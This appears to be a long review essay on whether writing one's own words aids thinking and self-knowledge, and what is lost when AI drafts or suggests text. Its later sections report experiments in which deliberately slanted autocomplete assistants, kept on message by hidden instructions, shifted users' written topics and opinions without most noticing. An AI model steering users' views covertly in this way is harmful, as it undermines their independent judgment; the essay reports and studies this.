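In a 1992 experiment, Galbraith compared how many new ideas people produced when they wrote full text with how many others produced when they only made notes. The result depended on self-monitoring, a personality trait defined as how far people adapt what they express to the social situation. Low self-monitors, who tend to say what they feel whatever the audience, had more new ideas when they wrote full text, while high self-monitors had more when they made notes. Later experiments found a similar pattern when comparing writing from an outline with writing after settling only on an overall goal. Outlines helped high self-monitors find new ideas, while low self-monitors found more without one. Both types reported about the same improvement in their understanding of the topic.

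This would mean that some people lose more than others when they type bullet points and ask an AI for a draft. High self-monitors may discover most of their ideas while making the points, but low self-monitors would have discovered more by writing the sentences, which they leave to the AI.

Baaijen and Galbraith also recorded writers' keystrokes to see how those who reported a discovery had worked. Writers were more likely to report one if they produced sentences spontaneously and if they revised the text as a whole. One of these activities was associated with better finished texts and the other with worse ones. So people can't judge from the quality of an email how much its writer learned by writing it, and Marta might have found her objection while writing a clumsy draft she would be embarrassed to send. Galbraith and Baaijen see this as a basic conflict in writing between working out what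 one thinks and organising it for a reader.

The keystroke study shows which activities go together with discovery, but not that they cause it. Writers also judged their own gains in understanding, and people can feel that they understand something better when they do not. Writers' beliefs about writing seem to matter as well. In an experiment with 84 university students, Baaijen, Galbraith and de Glopper (2014) found that these beliefs affected how far people developed their understanding and whether an outline helped them.

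### Learning by writing and explaining

Education researchers have measured understanding with tests rather than writers' own ratings. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments in which some school pupils wrote about what they were studying and others did not. Those who wrote learned more, with an effect size of 0.30. The benefit was similar in all three subjects and from primary through secondary school.

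Explaining material to oneself, in writing or aloud, helps more. In *Inducing Self-Explanation* (2018), Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons from 64 research reports. In a typical experiment, students studied a text or a worked problem, and some got prompts to explain each step or say why it was correct. The students with prompts learned more, with an effect size of 0.55. They also learned more than students who received a ready-made explanation, though by a smaller margin.

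That last comparison is the closest to AI help, since a chatbot can give anyone a ready-made explanation. It suggests that students gain something from working out an explanation that they don't gain from reading one. But the benefit may come from looking for the connection between each step and the one before it, which a student has to do to explain the step. She might benefit just as much if she found the connection without putting it into a sentence. Peters, in a thesis on learning through writing, cites 2025 work by Galbraith and colleagues for the stronger claim that writing helps people learn and that thinking or speaking does not. That is hard to reconcile with the research on self-explanation, in which many students benefited from explaining things aloud.

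These experiments also measured students' understanding of subjects where a teacher could mark their answers. They are good evidence that Marta would understand the museum's budget better if she explained it in her own words, but indirect evidence at best that using her own words would help her work out what she thinks.

### Finding the gaps in what one knows

When people try to explain something, they often discover that they understand it less well than they thought. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students then wrote a detailed, step-by-step account of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again, and their ratings fell. Ratings fell much less, or not at all,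 when students had to recall facts such as capital cities, describe procedures or retell film plots. People apparently have a fair idea of which facts and stories they know, but they mistake general familiarity with a device for an understanding of how it works.

Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tried the same with political policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People who explained step by step how a policy would work rated their understanding lower afterwards and took less extreme positions. People who listed reasons for their position did not moderate their views. The study became well known because it suggested a simple way to calm political arguments.

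Crawford and Ruscio reproduced only part of the finding in three preregistered replications, published in 2021, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly.

So explaining how something works seems to make people better at judging what they know, but there is little reason to expect it to change their opinions. It could still improve Marta's judgment. If she tried to explain how closing for two days would save money, she might realise that she doesn't know whether the guards would lose hours or work other days, and she could then ask. If a model wrote the explanation for her, it would probably read fluently, and she might never notice that she couldn't have written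 it herself.

Her email is less likely to have this effect than a step-by-step explanation, because she is writing it to argue against the plan. Judging by Crawford and Ruscio's results, someone who writes out her own case may become more confident in it than she has reason to be. People who praise writing as a way of thinking tend not to mention this.

### Reasons that lead people astray

In some experiments, people who put their reasons into words made worse choices than people who did not. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between a student's ratings and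 the trained tasters' ranking was 0.55 among students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 among those who had (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none).

In a second experiment, students chose which psychology courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons were less inclined towards the courses that former students had rated highly.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they give ones that come to mind easily and sound plausible, such as that a jam is lumpy. They then adjust their opinion to fit those reasons. The reasons may be true, but they leave out whatever people noticed but couldn't put into words.

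Disagreeing with experts about jam does not show that a student chose badly, because the student may have unusual tastes. In 1993, Wilson and several colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge their own choices. They let people choose a poster to take home and telephoned them a few weeks later. Those who had written about their reasons before choosing picked different kinds of poster from the others and were less satisfied with their choice. The samples in these studies were small by today's standards, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

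Taylor's view allows for this result and makes it more troubling, because if putting a preference into words shapes it, poor wording can shape it badly. An AI model may be especially good at producing the kind of reason that caused the trouble, one that sounds plausible and would apply to almost anyone. No participant in these experiments used AI, though, and a person may find a suggested reason easier to reject than one she thought of herself.

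### Describing a face

Describing something that is hard to put into words can also impair memory of it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber's face, while others listed American states and their capitals. In a line-up, those who had described the face picked out the robber 25 percentage points less often.

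Later studies often found smaller effects, and in 2014 more than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment in two versions, following plans they had registered in advance. When participants described the robber straight after the video and then did another task for 20 minutes, the description reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. When they did the other task first and described him just before the line-up, it reduced them by 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. In the second version, the memory was 20 minutes old and the line-up followed at once, so the experiment can't show which of these made the description more harmful.

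This seems to conflict with the generation effect, in which producing words helped people remember, but the two tasks tested memory for different things. In Slamecka and Graf's experiments, people had to recall the word they had produced, such as "fast". Someone who describes a robber as having a thin face and dark hair has to recognise one particular face, and the description would fit thousands of men. Collingwood's contrast between describing an emotion and expressing it rests on the same point, that general words leave out what makes a thing individual.

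### When one's own wording is worth having

People seem to gain most from putting a thought into words when they can express most of what matters and check what they have said. A student explaining a proof can check whether each line follows from the last, and a person explaining how a lock works notices when she can't describe the next step. In the jam and poster studies, much of what mattered was hard to put into words, and people had no way to tell that their reasons were incomplete.

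Marta's email contains both kinds of material. Her point about the school groups is easy to state, and she can check the bookings. If she lets a model find and word such points, she may lose a chance to discover them or to notice what she doesn't know. She may also feel, but be unable to explain, that the museum would become a sadder place to work. Putting this feeling into words herself is riskier, because she might replace it with a reason that is easier to defend, such as visitor numbers, and then argue for that. A model might not protect her from this mistake, since it would have to infer the feeling from whatever she managed to type.

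It would also help her to write about how the plan would work before she writes about why she opposes it. Working through a normal Tuesday under the new schedule could show her what she had overlooked, while listing objections is more likely to make her surer of her existing view. And she doesn't have to put everything into words at once. She could tell her colleague that the school groups are a problem and that something else bothers her, but she can't yet explain what.

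## Writing about feelings and experience, with and without AI

Marta can check the school bookings, but she has no such record of what upsets her. People have long kept diaries to work out what upsets them, and since the 1980s psychologists have tested whether writing about a painful experience helps. In expressive writing, as they call it, participants write about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a difficult experience, usually for 15 to 20 minutes at a time over three to five sessions. They can ignore spelling and grammar, because the exercise is meant to help them rather than produce a good text. These experiments are therefore a better guide than studies using word lists or school essays to what people might lose when a model writes about their feelings for them.

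### The first experiment

In *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, Pennebaker and Beall (1986) had 46 American students write for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. A control group described trivial things, such as their living room or their shoes. The other three groups wrote about traumatic experiences of their own. One described only what had happened, one only their feelings about it, and one both. Many of the essays were harrowing. One woman wrote about her brother, who drowned on his first sailing trip alone after she had taught him to sail.

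The students who wrote about both events and feelings were in a worse mood straight afterwards than the control group. But over the next six months they made no more visits to the university health centre for illness than in the eleven weeks before the experiment, averaging about 0.5 visits each. In the other three groups, the average rose from about 0.3 visits to between 1.3 and 1.6. We would expect some rise, because the second period was more than twice as long.

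This evidence is weak. Each group had 11 or 12 students, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Pennebaker and Beall also told the students after the last session that writing might improve their health, which could have affected who went to the doctor. They called their results promising rather than definitive.

The experiment also provides little evidence about self-knowledge. When Pennebaker and Beall asked four months later whether the study had had lasting effects, 7 of the 31 trauma writers who replied gave a rating of at least 4 out of 7. One said that writing "helped me understand how I felt and why". This is the benefit Marta would want, but the quote is only one student's impression.

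### How large the benefit is

Expressive writing helps a little on average. Frattaroli (2006), in *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators*, combined 146 randomised studies, including some in which people talked instead of writing or wrote about positive topics. The average effect corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of 0.15, which is below the conventional threshold for a small effect. In Frattaroli's illustration, if half of all participants in a study improved, 54% of those who wrote about their feelings would improve, compared with 46% of the others.

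An earlier meta-analysis of 13 studies found an effect about three times as large, but Frattaroli included many more unpublished studies, which tend to have weaker results. She found larger effects when people wrote in private, for at least 15 minutes and in at least three sessions. In eight studies that met most of the favourable conditions, the average effect was equivalent to a *d* of about 0.4. She considers even the overall average effect worthwhile, since the exercise takes about an hour in total and is free.

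Other reviewers disagree about whether expressive writing has any psychological benefit. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* lists meta-analyses from 2015 and 2019 that found benefits, and others from 2005 and 2018 that found no improvement in psychological outcomes.

Writing can also make people feel worse for longer than an evening. In *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress*, Vukčević Marković, Bjekić and Priebe (2020) randomly assigned 120 Serbian-speaking adults to two groups. One group wrote about their lives in the COVID-19 pandemic five times over two weeks, while the other relied on their usual sources of support. The day after the last session, the writers were more stressed than the others. A month later, the researchers found no difference between the groups. The timing may have mattered, because it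 is hard to come to terms with an event while it is still going on.

Nearly all these studies measured health or distress. Frattaroli found that the writers were more likely than the control groups to try to make sense of what had happened, though they may not have understood it correctly. She found too little evidence to conclude that writing changed people's general view of the world or how they coped with problems. So this research offers modest support for the idea that putting feelings into words helps people, and much less for the idea that it helps them understand themselves.

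### Why it might work

Frattaroli quotes the psychologist Laura King, who concluded in 2002 that expressive writing has health benefits and that "no one really knows why". The reason matters here because an AI model could do some of the writer's work and leave the rest to her.

Pennebaker and Beall started from the idea that inhibition, or keeping a painful experience to oneself, takes effort that strains the body over the years. Writing about the experience would relieve that strain. If so, people should gain most from writing about things they have never told anyone. One experiment in 1992 found no such advantage, although Frattaroli found larger effects in studies that asked for undisclosed topics.

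Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996) had some students write about a trauma that had never happened to them as if it had. According to Frattaroli, these students later made fewer visits to the doctor for illness than a control group, as did students who wrote about real traumas. Revealing a secret can't explain the benefit to the students whose traumas were imagined.

A second explanation is exposure. Therapists treat phobias by having people face what they fear until it frightens them less, and writing about a painful memory several times might work the same way. This would explain why three or more sessions seem to help more than one or two. But only some experiments have found that writing reduces unwanted thoughts about the event.

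The third explanation is that writing helps people build a coherent story out of a confusing experience. In 1990 Pennebaker and his colleagues asked participants who had benefited from writing why it had helped. Most said it had given them insight, and few spoke of letting their feelings out. Pennebaker then had a computer count words in the essays from his first five experiments. The participants who benefited most used more and more words about causes (such as "because") and insight (such as "know") as the sessions went on. Those who did not benefit showed no such increase.

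Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014), in *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, found a similar pattern in heart patients. They randomly assigned 121 people who had just had a heart attack to write for 20 minutes on three days about their feelings on the attack or their daily activities in the year before it. Among the 89 who remained in the study three months later, those who had written about their feelings reported a better quality of life. This benefit was associated with increasing use of insight, causal and positive emotion words.

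As Smyth and colleagues point out, the word counts are only correlational. Researchers randomly assigned people to write about their feelings, but not to use "because" more often. People who were already recovering may have found their experience easier to explain. Or a talk with a friend between sessions may have both cheered someone up and given her an explanation to write down. The counts also don't measure understanding, since "I know it happened because of me" contains an insight word and a causal word but may be wrong.

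In *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*, Stapleton, Zhang and Berman (2021) rank this explanation among the least supported. They see more evidence for inhibition, exposure and self-regulation. Self-regulation is the idea that people gain confidence by watching themselves express painful feelings and stay in control of them. It can explain the findings on imaginary traumas, since a person can practise handling strong feelings by writing an invented story.

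In one experiment, students who had been through at least two difficult events wrote about one of them. Afterwards they felt stronger and less upset about that event than about the other. This suggests that at least some of the benefit comes from dealing with a particular experience, not just from the act of writing.

People may also benefit simply from naming an emotion, which psychologists call affect labelling. In 2007 Matthew Lieberman and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at photographs of emotional faces and chose either which of two emotion words fitted the face or which of two first names fitted the person's sex. The amygdala, a part of the brain that responds strongly to threats, was less active when they chose an emotion word than when they chose a name. The participants were labelling other people's emotions, and lower amygdala activity doesn't mean that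 anyone understood their own feelings better. But the effect appeared even though the experimenters supplied the words.

### What each explanation predicts about AI

Suppose Marta's unease about the closures goes back to last year's cuts, when she had to tell a friend at the museum that her job was gone. One evening she decides to write about that conversation and opens a chatbot instead of a notebook.

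If writing helps because Marta stops holding something back, the benefit depends on how much she tells the model. She discloses a lot if she types three pages about the conversation, even if the model then tidies the prose, but almost nothing if she types only "write a diary entry about feeling bad at work". She may also hold back more than she would in a notebook, because the company that runs the chatbot can store what she types. Frattaroli found larger effects when researchers did not collect what people had written.

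If writing helps through exposure, Marta needs to spend time with the memory. A draft that appears in seconds cuts that time short, and a hopeful ending might spare her the part she needs to face. Self-regulation also depends on what she does herself, because she can't gain confidence in handling her feelings by reading a model's calm description of them.

If writing helps Marta because she builds a coherent story, the model would be doing that part for her. She might still make the story her own by reading it closely, just as students learn something from ready-made explanations, though less than from their own. But the story could also be wrong, because Marta's notes may not mention why she was the one who had to break the news, and a model could easily make up a reason. The affect-labelling account predicts the least loss, provided that she chooses the word herself. For example, a model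 could offer "guilty", "angry" and "ashamed", and she could pick the one that fits.

Most of these explanations therefore give Marta little reason to worry if she writes a full account and a model then tidies it up. By then she has disclosed the experience, spent time with it and found that she can describe it. Only the coherent-story explanation suggests that she could lose something at that stage, because the model might connect the events for her.

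### Gratitude writing with two kinds of help

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI help in an experiment with 401 people. Participants wrote for at least 15 minutes about what they were grateful for, either in a letter to someone they appreciated or in a private reflection. Half had a co-writing assistant, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused for about a second. For example, it suggested "thank you for always being there for me" to a person who had just begun a letter. The others had scaffolding, which showed them a question after 20 seconds without typing, such as how a friendship had influenced their experience of a hobby.

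Participants rated their feelings before and after writing. Bui and colleagues subtracted scores for negative feelings from scores for positive ones to get an affect balance, which could range from −24 to 24. It rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points with co-writing, while with scaffolding it stayed the same or fell by up to half a point. But when participants divided the ownership of their text between themselves and the AI, those with scaffolding claimed a larger share. On a separate scale measuring how much the text felt like their own, ratings did not differ between the two kinds of help.

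No group wrote without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either assistant was better or worse than writing unaided, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured the effects immediately after a single session. A good mood at that point may predict lasting benefit poorly, since the students in Pennebaker and Beall's study who later did best had felt worse right after writing. Gratitude is also much easier to write about than trauma.

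The evidence for co-writing's advantage is not very strong either. Bui and colleagues tested six measures of well-being without correcting for multiple tests. With a standard correction, the difference in affect balance would narrowly remain statistically significant, but the difference in positive feelings alone would not. Technical faults may also have contributed to the advantage. In the scaffolding group, 16% said that the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% in the co-writing group.

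The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens when a model writes most of the text, because the co-writers accepted an average of only 12% of suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted more felt that the text was less their own, and their well-being did not improve significantly more. For people who rarely used the suggested words, a suggestion could work much like a question. One such participant said that seeing them "spurred my thought process".

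The participants' comments suggest that the scaffolding group may have reflected more than the co-writers. In the scaffolding group, 12% said the assistant made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of the co-writers. The co-writers complained more often that the assistant interrupted their train of thought. One said they had something in mind, "then boom, I am reading what it is writing".

People seem to have still opened up with both kinds of help, as the inhibition account would predict for people who write most of the text themselves. Bui and colleagues had a language model rate how much each text revealed, on a scale from 1 to 3, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of help. However, the average ratings were between 2.6 and 2.9, so the scale left little room to show a difference.

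### Having a model retell the story

In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience in their own words, following instructions adapted from Pennebaker's. A language model then rewrote each account in the first person using cognitive reframing, a technique therapists use to help people replace self-defeating thoughts with more constructive ones. For example, "I failed" might become "I am learning".

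After reading the new version of their account, 61% of participants had fewer negative feelings and 75% felt their emotions less intensely. But 79% felt less ownership of the text, and 68% thought it represented their current self less well than the original. Just over half found it closer to the person they wanted to be.

Some of the relief might have come without the model. Researchers generally assume that the low mood after writing about a painful experience lifts within an hour or two. Yang and colleagues also had no comparison group of people who simply reread their own accounts or took a break.

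Participants' comments about particular words are more informative. One woman had never considered what she gained from a past relationship until she read the word "beneficial" in the model's version. Another was struck by the word "often" because it captured a feeling that came and went, and a flat statement would have been too absolute. A third said that writing had required him to feel something and work out how to phrase it at the same time, but with the model's version in front of him he could just reflect. His comment fits Hayes's view that the parts of composing compete for the same limited attention.

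Others objected to the model's rewrites. A woman who had described her worry in detail, right up to the last moment, complained that the rewrite "smoothed over all the jagged parts". A man whose visa status kept him from visiting his family called the model's line about finding ways to stay connected "empty talk". These participants could see what was missing because they had just written their own version.

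The lower sense of ownership may simply have been accurate, as with the essays written with ChatGPT. It is also unsurprising that the text fitted people's current selves less well, since reframing is meant to offer them a different view. The risk to self-knowledge is that a person might mistake the new view for a description of how she already feels. For example, a model might write that Marta has made her peace with last year's cuts when she hasn't, though that may be a good thing to aim for.

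### Feeling sorry and saying so

People also use AI to express their feelings to others. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles about using AI to write to a romantic partner or interpret the partner's messages. They distinguish feeling labour, the inner work of having an emotion and living with it, from articulation labour, the work of putting it into words that a partner can take in. Only the second can be delegated, since a friend or a chatbot can draft an apology but cannot feel remorse for the person making it.

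Many users described the model as a translator for feelings they already had. One knew they were sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive, and another insisted that "the feelings are mine". If they are right, they lose little self-knowledge by letting the model choose the words, because they knew how they felt before they asked for help.

But these accounts can't establish that. Only 62 of the 131 items came from people describing their own use of AI, and Wang and Luppi searched for phrases that tend to turn up hidden or disputed cases. More importantly, users can't report what they would have noticed if they had written the message themselves. A good apology, for example, says what the person did wrong. Someone who asks for "a heartfelt apology" may be sorry without having worked out what for, and the model's wording can keep both him and his partner from noticing.

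Partners often objected when they found out that AI had written the messages they received. One woman posted that ChatGPT had written every card her husband had given her and every apology he had made over several months. The most popular reply was about the lying, but she had also lost a way to tell whether he understood what he was apologising for. Another partner noticed that all the long, emotional messages had begun to sound the same.

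Wang and Luppi accept that feeling and articulation can't always be separated. One user could not tell "whether I was angry or just hurt" until typing it out to ChatGPT. If this happens often, they write, it would be better to see feeling and articulation as ends of a spectrum. This is close to Collingwood's view that people find out what they feel by expressing it. But the user did the typing and ChatGPT replied with a question, so the case supports using AI as scaffolding for one's own writing, not having it write drafts.

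### Recognising a feeling in a draft

The best argument for letting a model suggest the words is that some people can't find them on their own. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings. According to Frattaroli, some researchers expect them to gain less from expressive writing because they struggle to name the emotions they are supposed to write about. Wang and Luppi write that many men learn early not to put their feelings into words. Without AI, such a person might well write nothing, so a model's draft could be his first chance to consider whether he is hurt or ashamed.

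One of Yang's participants found it hard to name feelings when several were mixed together, and said the model's version helped separate them. Lieberman's experiment also suggests that people can benefit from naming an emotion when someone else supplies the words. But his participants could look at a face to see which word fitted. Marta can't check a word against her own feeling in that way, and it might seem right only because the AI suggested it. Participants in a study cited by Wang and Luppi worried that AI could convince people that "they feel more or less than they really do".

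If Marta reads in the draft that she feels guilty about last year's cuts, she can look for evidence outside the draft. If she does feel guilty, she might remember that she has avoided her friend ever since, or notice that she wants to apologise. If she is angry instead, she is more likely to keep going over what the director said and to feel no need to apologise. She will find this easier if, like Yang's participants, she has written her own account first, because she can then see whether the guilt was already in it or the model added it.

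## How suggested sentences change what people write and believe

Inline suggestions appear while a writer is still working out what to say, so she has no finished version of her own to compare them with. Researchers have studied how writers respond to these suggestions and whether their opinions change afterwards.

### Reactive writing, step by step

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Whenever someone stopped typing for about two seconds, an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested a continuation. The researchers had set up the assistant to either praise or criticise social media, and told participants this only at the end. Straight after writing, each participant watched a replay of the session with an interviewer,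 who paused it at key moments to ask what they had been thinking.

Participants first looked for their own ideas. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another of a wife who had lost friends in political arguments online. When they stopped typing to plan the next sentence, a suggestion appeared. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," and started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

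After reading a suggestion, people also stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and instead asked whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen. Several said this took less effort. In Hayes's terms, they were evaluating before they had proposed anything.

Many participants accepted sentences they would not have written, as long as they found nothing to object to. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions, explaining that "they weren't wrong". Others admired the polished style and took it as a sign of expertise. One participant read each suggestion in full at first, but after about four sentences was pressing the tab key without reading to the end.

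Participants then shortened the accepted text, swapped words or added an example from their lives, but they usually kept the main idea. One deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, but kept the rest. People who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it in their own text, so their topic still came from the assistant.

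Three of the 19 found the assistant mostly a nuisance. The others generally felt in control because they could refuse or change any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which suggestions they saw. Suppose Marta checks the claim about visitor numbers and finds that it is true. She is right to accept it, but checking it took up the pause in which she might have thought of the school groups. She can't find out what the suggestions leave out by checking them one at a time.

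Interviews like these rely on people knowing why they did something, which Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment gives some reason to doubt. The replays helped participants remember what they had done, but not necessarily why.

### What people wrote about

Bhat and colleagues also analysed keystroke logs from 1,291 people who had done the same task in an earlier experiment. Of these, 462 wrote without AI, 423 with an assistant that favoured social media and 406 with one that criticised it. The researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or contact with friends and family.

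On average, people accepted about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in around 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated from the pauses of people writing alone that suggestions would have been visible to them for only 72 seconds, so people using the assistant probably spent the other 38 seconds or so reading and judging suggestions.

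The suggestions also influenced what people wrote about. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text by people who used it. The link between suggested topics and topics written about was weaker, but still present, in the words people had typed themselves:

| | All text | Only words people typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 2.0 |
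| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion, compared with none | 4.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Share of the variation in how much people wrote on each topic that suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |

If 20% of people would mention a topic anyway, four times the odds means that 50% mention it, and 1.7 times means about 30%.

These figures probably overstate the assistants' influence. A language model continues what a person has already typed, so someone who starts writing about bullying will get more suggestions about bullying. People and models also both tend to raise obvious topics. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

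The comparison between the groups is better evidence because the original experimenters assigned people to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those without AI, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The suggestions therefore changed the topics of the finished posts. Given the interviews, it is plausible but less certain that they also changed what people typed themselves.

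### The first evidence of changed opinions

The logs came from an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, was the first to show that a slanted writing assistant can change people's opinions as well as their text. The 1,506 participants, all in the United States, each wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers then hired other people to rate the opinion in each sentence.

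People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, arguing in 38% of their sentences that it is bad and in 28% that it is good. People whose assistant favoured or criticised social media were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's position as those who wrote alone, with an effect size of about 0.5 in both cases. Haste explains only part of this, since the effect size was still 0.34 among people who took four to six minutes.

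In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect on opinions was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the text, so some people had apparently written things they did not come to believe.

Few people noticed the slant. Among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with only 10% of those whose view it supported.

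Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view first might have made them feel committed to it. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same average views at the start, but the views they recalled differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant. Some people may have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. The difference is small, and people may instead have wanted to seem consistent. But someone who misremembers in this way can't tell that she has changed her mind, which makes this result the clearest sign in these experiments of harm to self-knowledge as well as independence.

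### More topics, and a measurement beforehand

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) addressed two weaknesses of the earlier experiment, which covered only one topic and took no measurement beforehand. The study included two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

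In the first, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, but got no suggestions.

People who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. That is as if about half of them had moved one step, for example from "not sure" towards "yes". Reading the same arguments in a list had a weaker effect, so encountering them while writing seems to have made them more persuasive. Perhaps people read a suggestion more closely than an item on a list, or persuaded themselves as they built on it.

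About 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, which biases any comparison with people who wrote alone, but the bias probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position.

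In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes one participant who typed "In my view", which the assistant continued by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not.

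The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards, but neither group's views shifted measurably less. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

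The failure is less surprising if people accept suggestions the way Bhat and colleagues describe. A warning that the assistant is biased may lead a writer to look for false sentences, and she may find none. To correct for the bias, she would have to think of the arguments the assistant left out, which is the thinking the suggestions interrupted. However, the researchers tested only two kinds of warning, and a more specific one placed next to a suggestion might work better.

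Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both studies of attitudes, and three of them also worked on *Reactive Writers*. The findings agree and the samples are large, but the results would be more convincing if another team had replicated them with its own software.

### Whether the new opinions are worse

People often change their minds for good reasons, and a suggested sentence can supply one. Someone who had never considered the constitutional argument against the death penalty may be better informed after reading it. An experiment that measures only how far opinions moved can't show whether people learned something or were manipulated.

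However, Jakesch and colleagues used two assistants that moved people's opinions about social media in opposite directions, so at least one must have failed to bring people closer to the right answer on average. Participants' opinions depended partly on which assistant they were randomly assigned, and most did not know that it took a side. That is a loss of independent judgment even for those who ended up nearer the truth.

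The same could be said of a person who grows up with one newspaper in the house, though a newspaper reader usually knows that an article is somebody else's opinion, and often knows the paper's politics. A writer who accepts an AI suggestion mid-sentence has fewer such reminders, especially once she has changed a few words and added a story from her own life.

Suggestions can also prompt people to think more. For *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025), Umarova, Wise and colleagues had 29 college students write two essays each, one with sentence suggestions and one with an assistant that asked questions. One student writing about climate change got an awkward suggestion about efficient road networks. The student wondered what it meant, looked up how city planning affects the climate and took the essay in that direction.

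Other participants spent their time polishing the AI's bland early sentences, and some finished whole essays without forming a clear opinion. One student had mostly sorted and repeated the AI's suggestions. This student first read the essay during the interview, laughed, and said it made no sense.

Umarova and colleagues concluded that the number of new ideas depended less on the type of assistant than on how actively the student looked for them. This is partly true by definition, because they classified sessions by whether the student or the AI contributed the ideas. Still, reactive writing is not inevitable. The student who looked up city planning also started from a suggestion, but used it to ask a new question instead of just deciding whether to agree.

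### Assistants that nobody told to take sides

The assistants in the attitude experiments were deliberately made to be strongly opinionated. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to go along with a writer who argued firmly for the other side, so they inserted hidden instructions throughout the text to keep it promoting the intended view. Their experiment shows what a company or government could do with a writing assistant, but it is weaker evidence about the assistants people use now.

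Today's assistants do produce slanted text, but the slant varies by model and depends on what the user asks for. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write speeches, letters, opinion pieces and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. When the request did not specify a side, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the proposals. xAI's Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50, and DeepSeek's model did so for 38. No model argued mostly against any proposal.

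The wording of the requests may partly explain this. One that was meant to be neutral asked for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which takes a side. Bruinsma and colleagues also used a language model to classify the texts and had not finished checking its classifications against human ratings.

When the request specified a side, the models followed it in 83% to 93% of texts for a proposal and at least 97% of texts against one. So if Marta types "I'm against it", she will almost certainly get a reply against the plan. If she asks only for an email about closing on Mondays and Tuesdays, the email's position will depend on the model. The models' default leanings therefore matter most to people who have not yet decided what they think.

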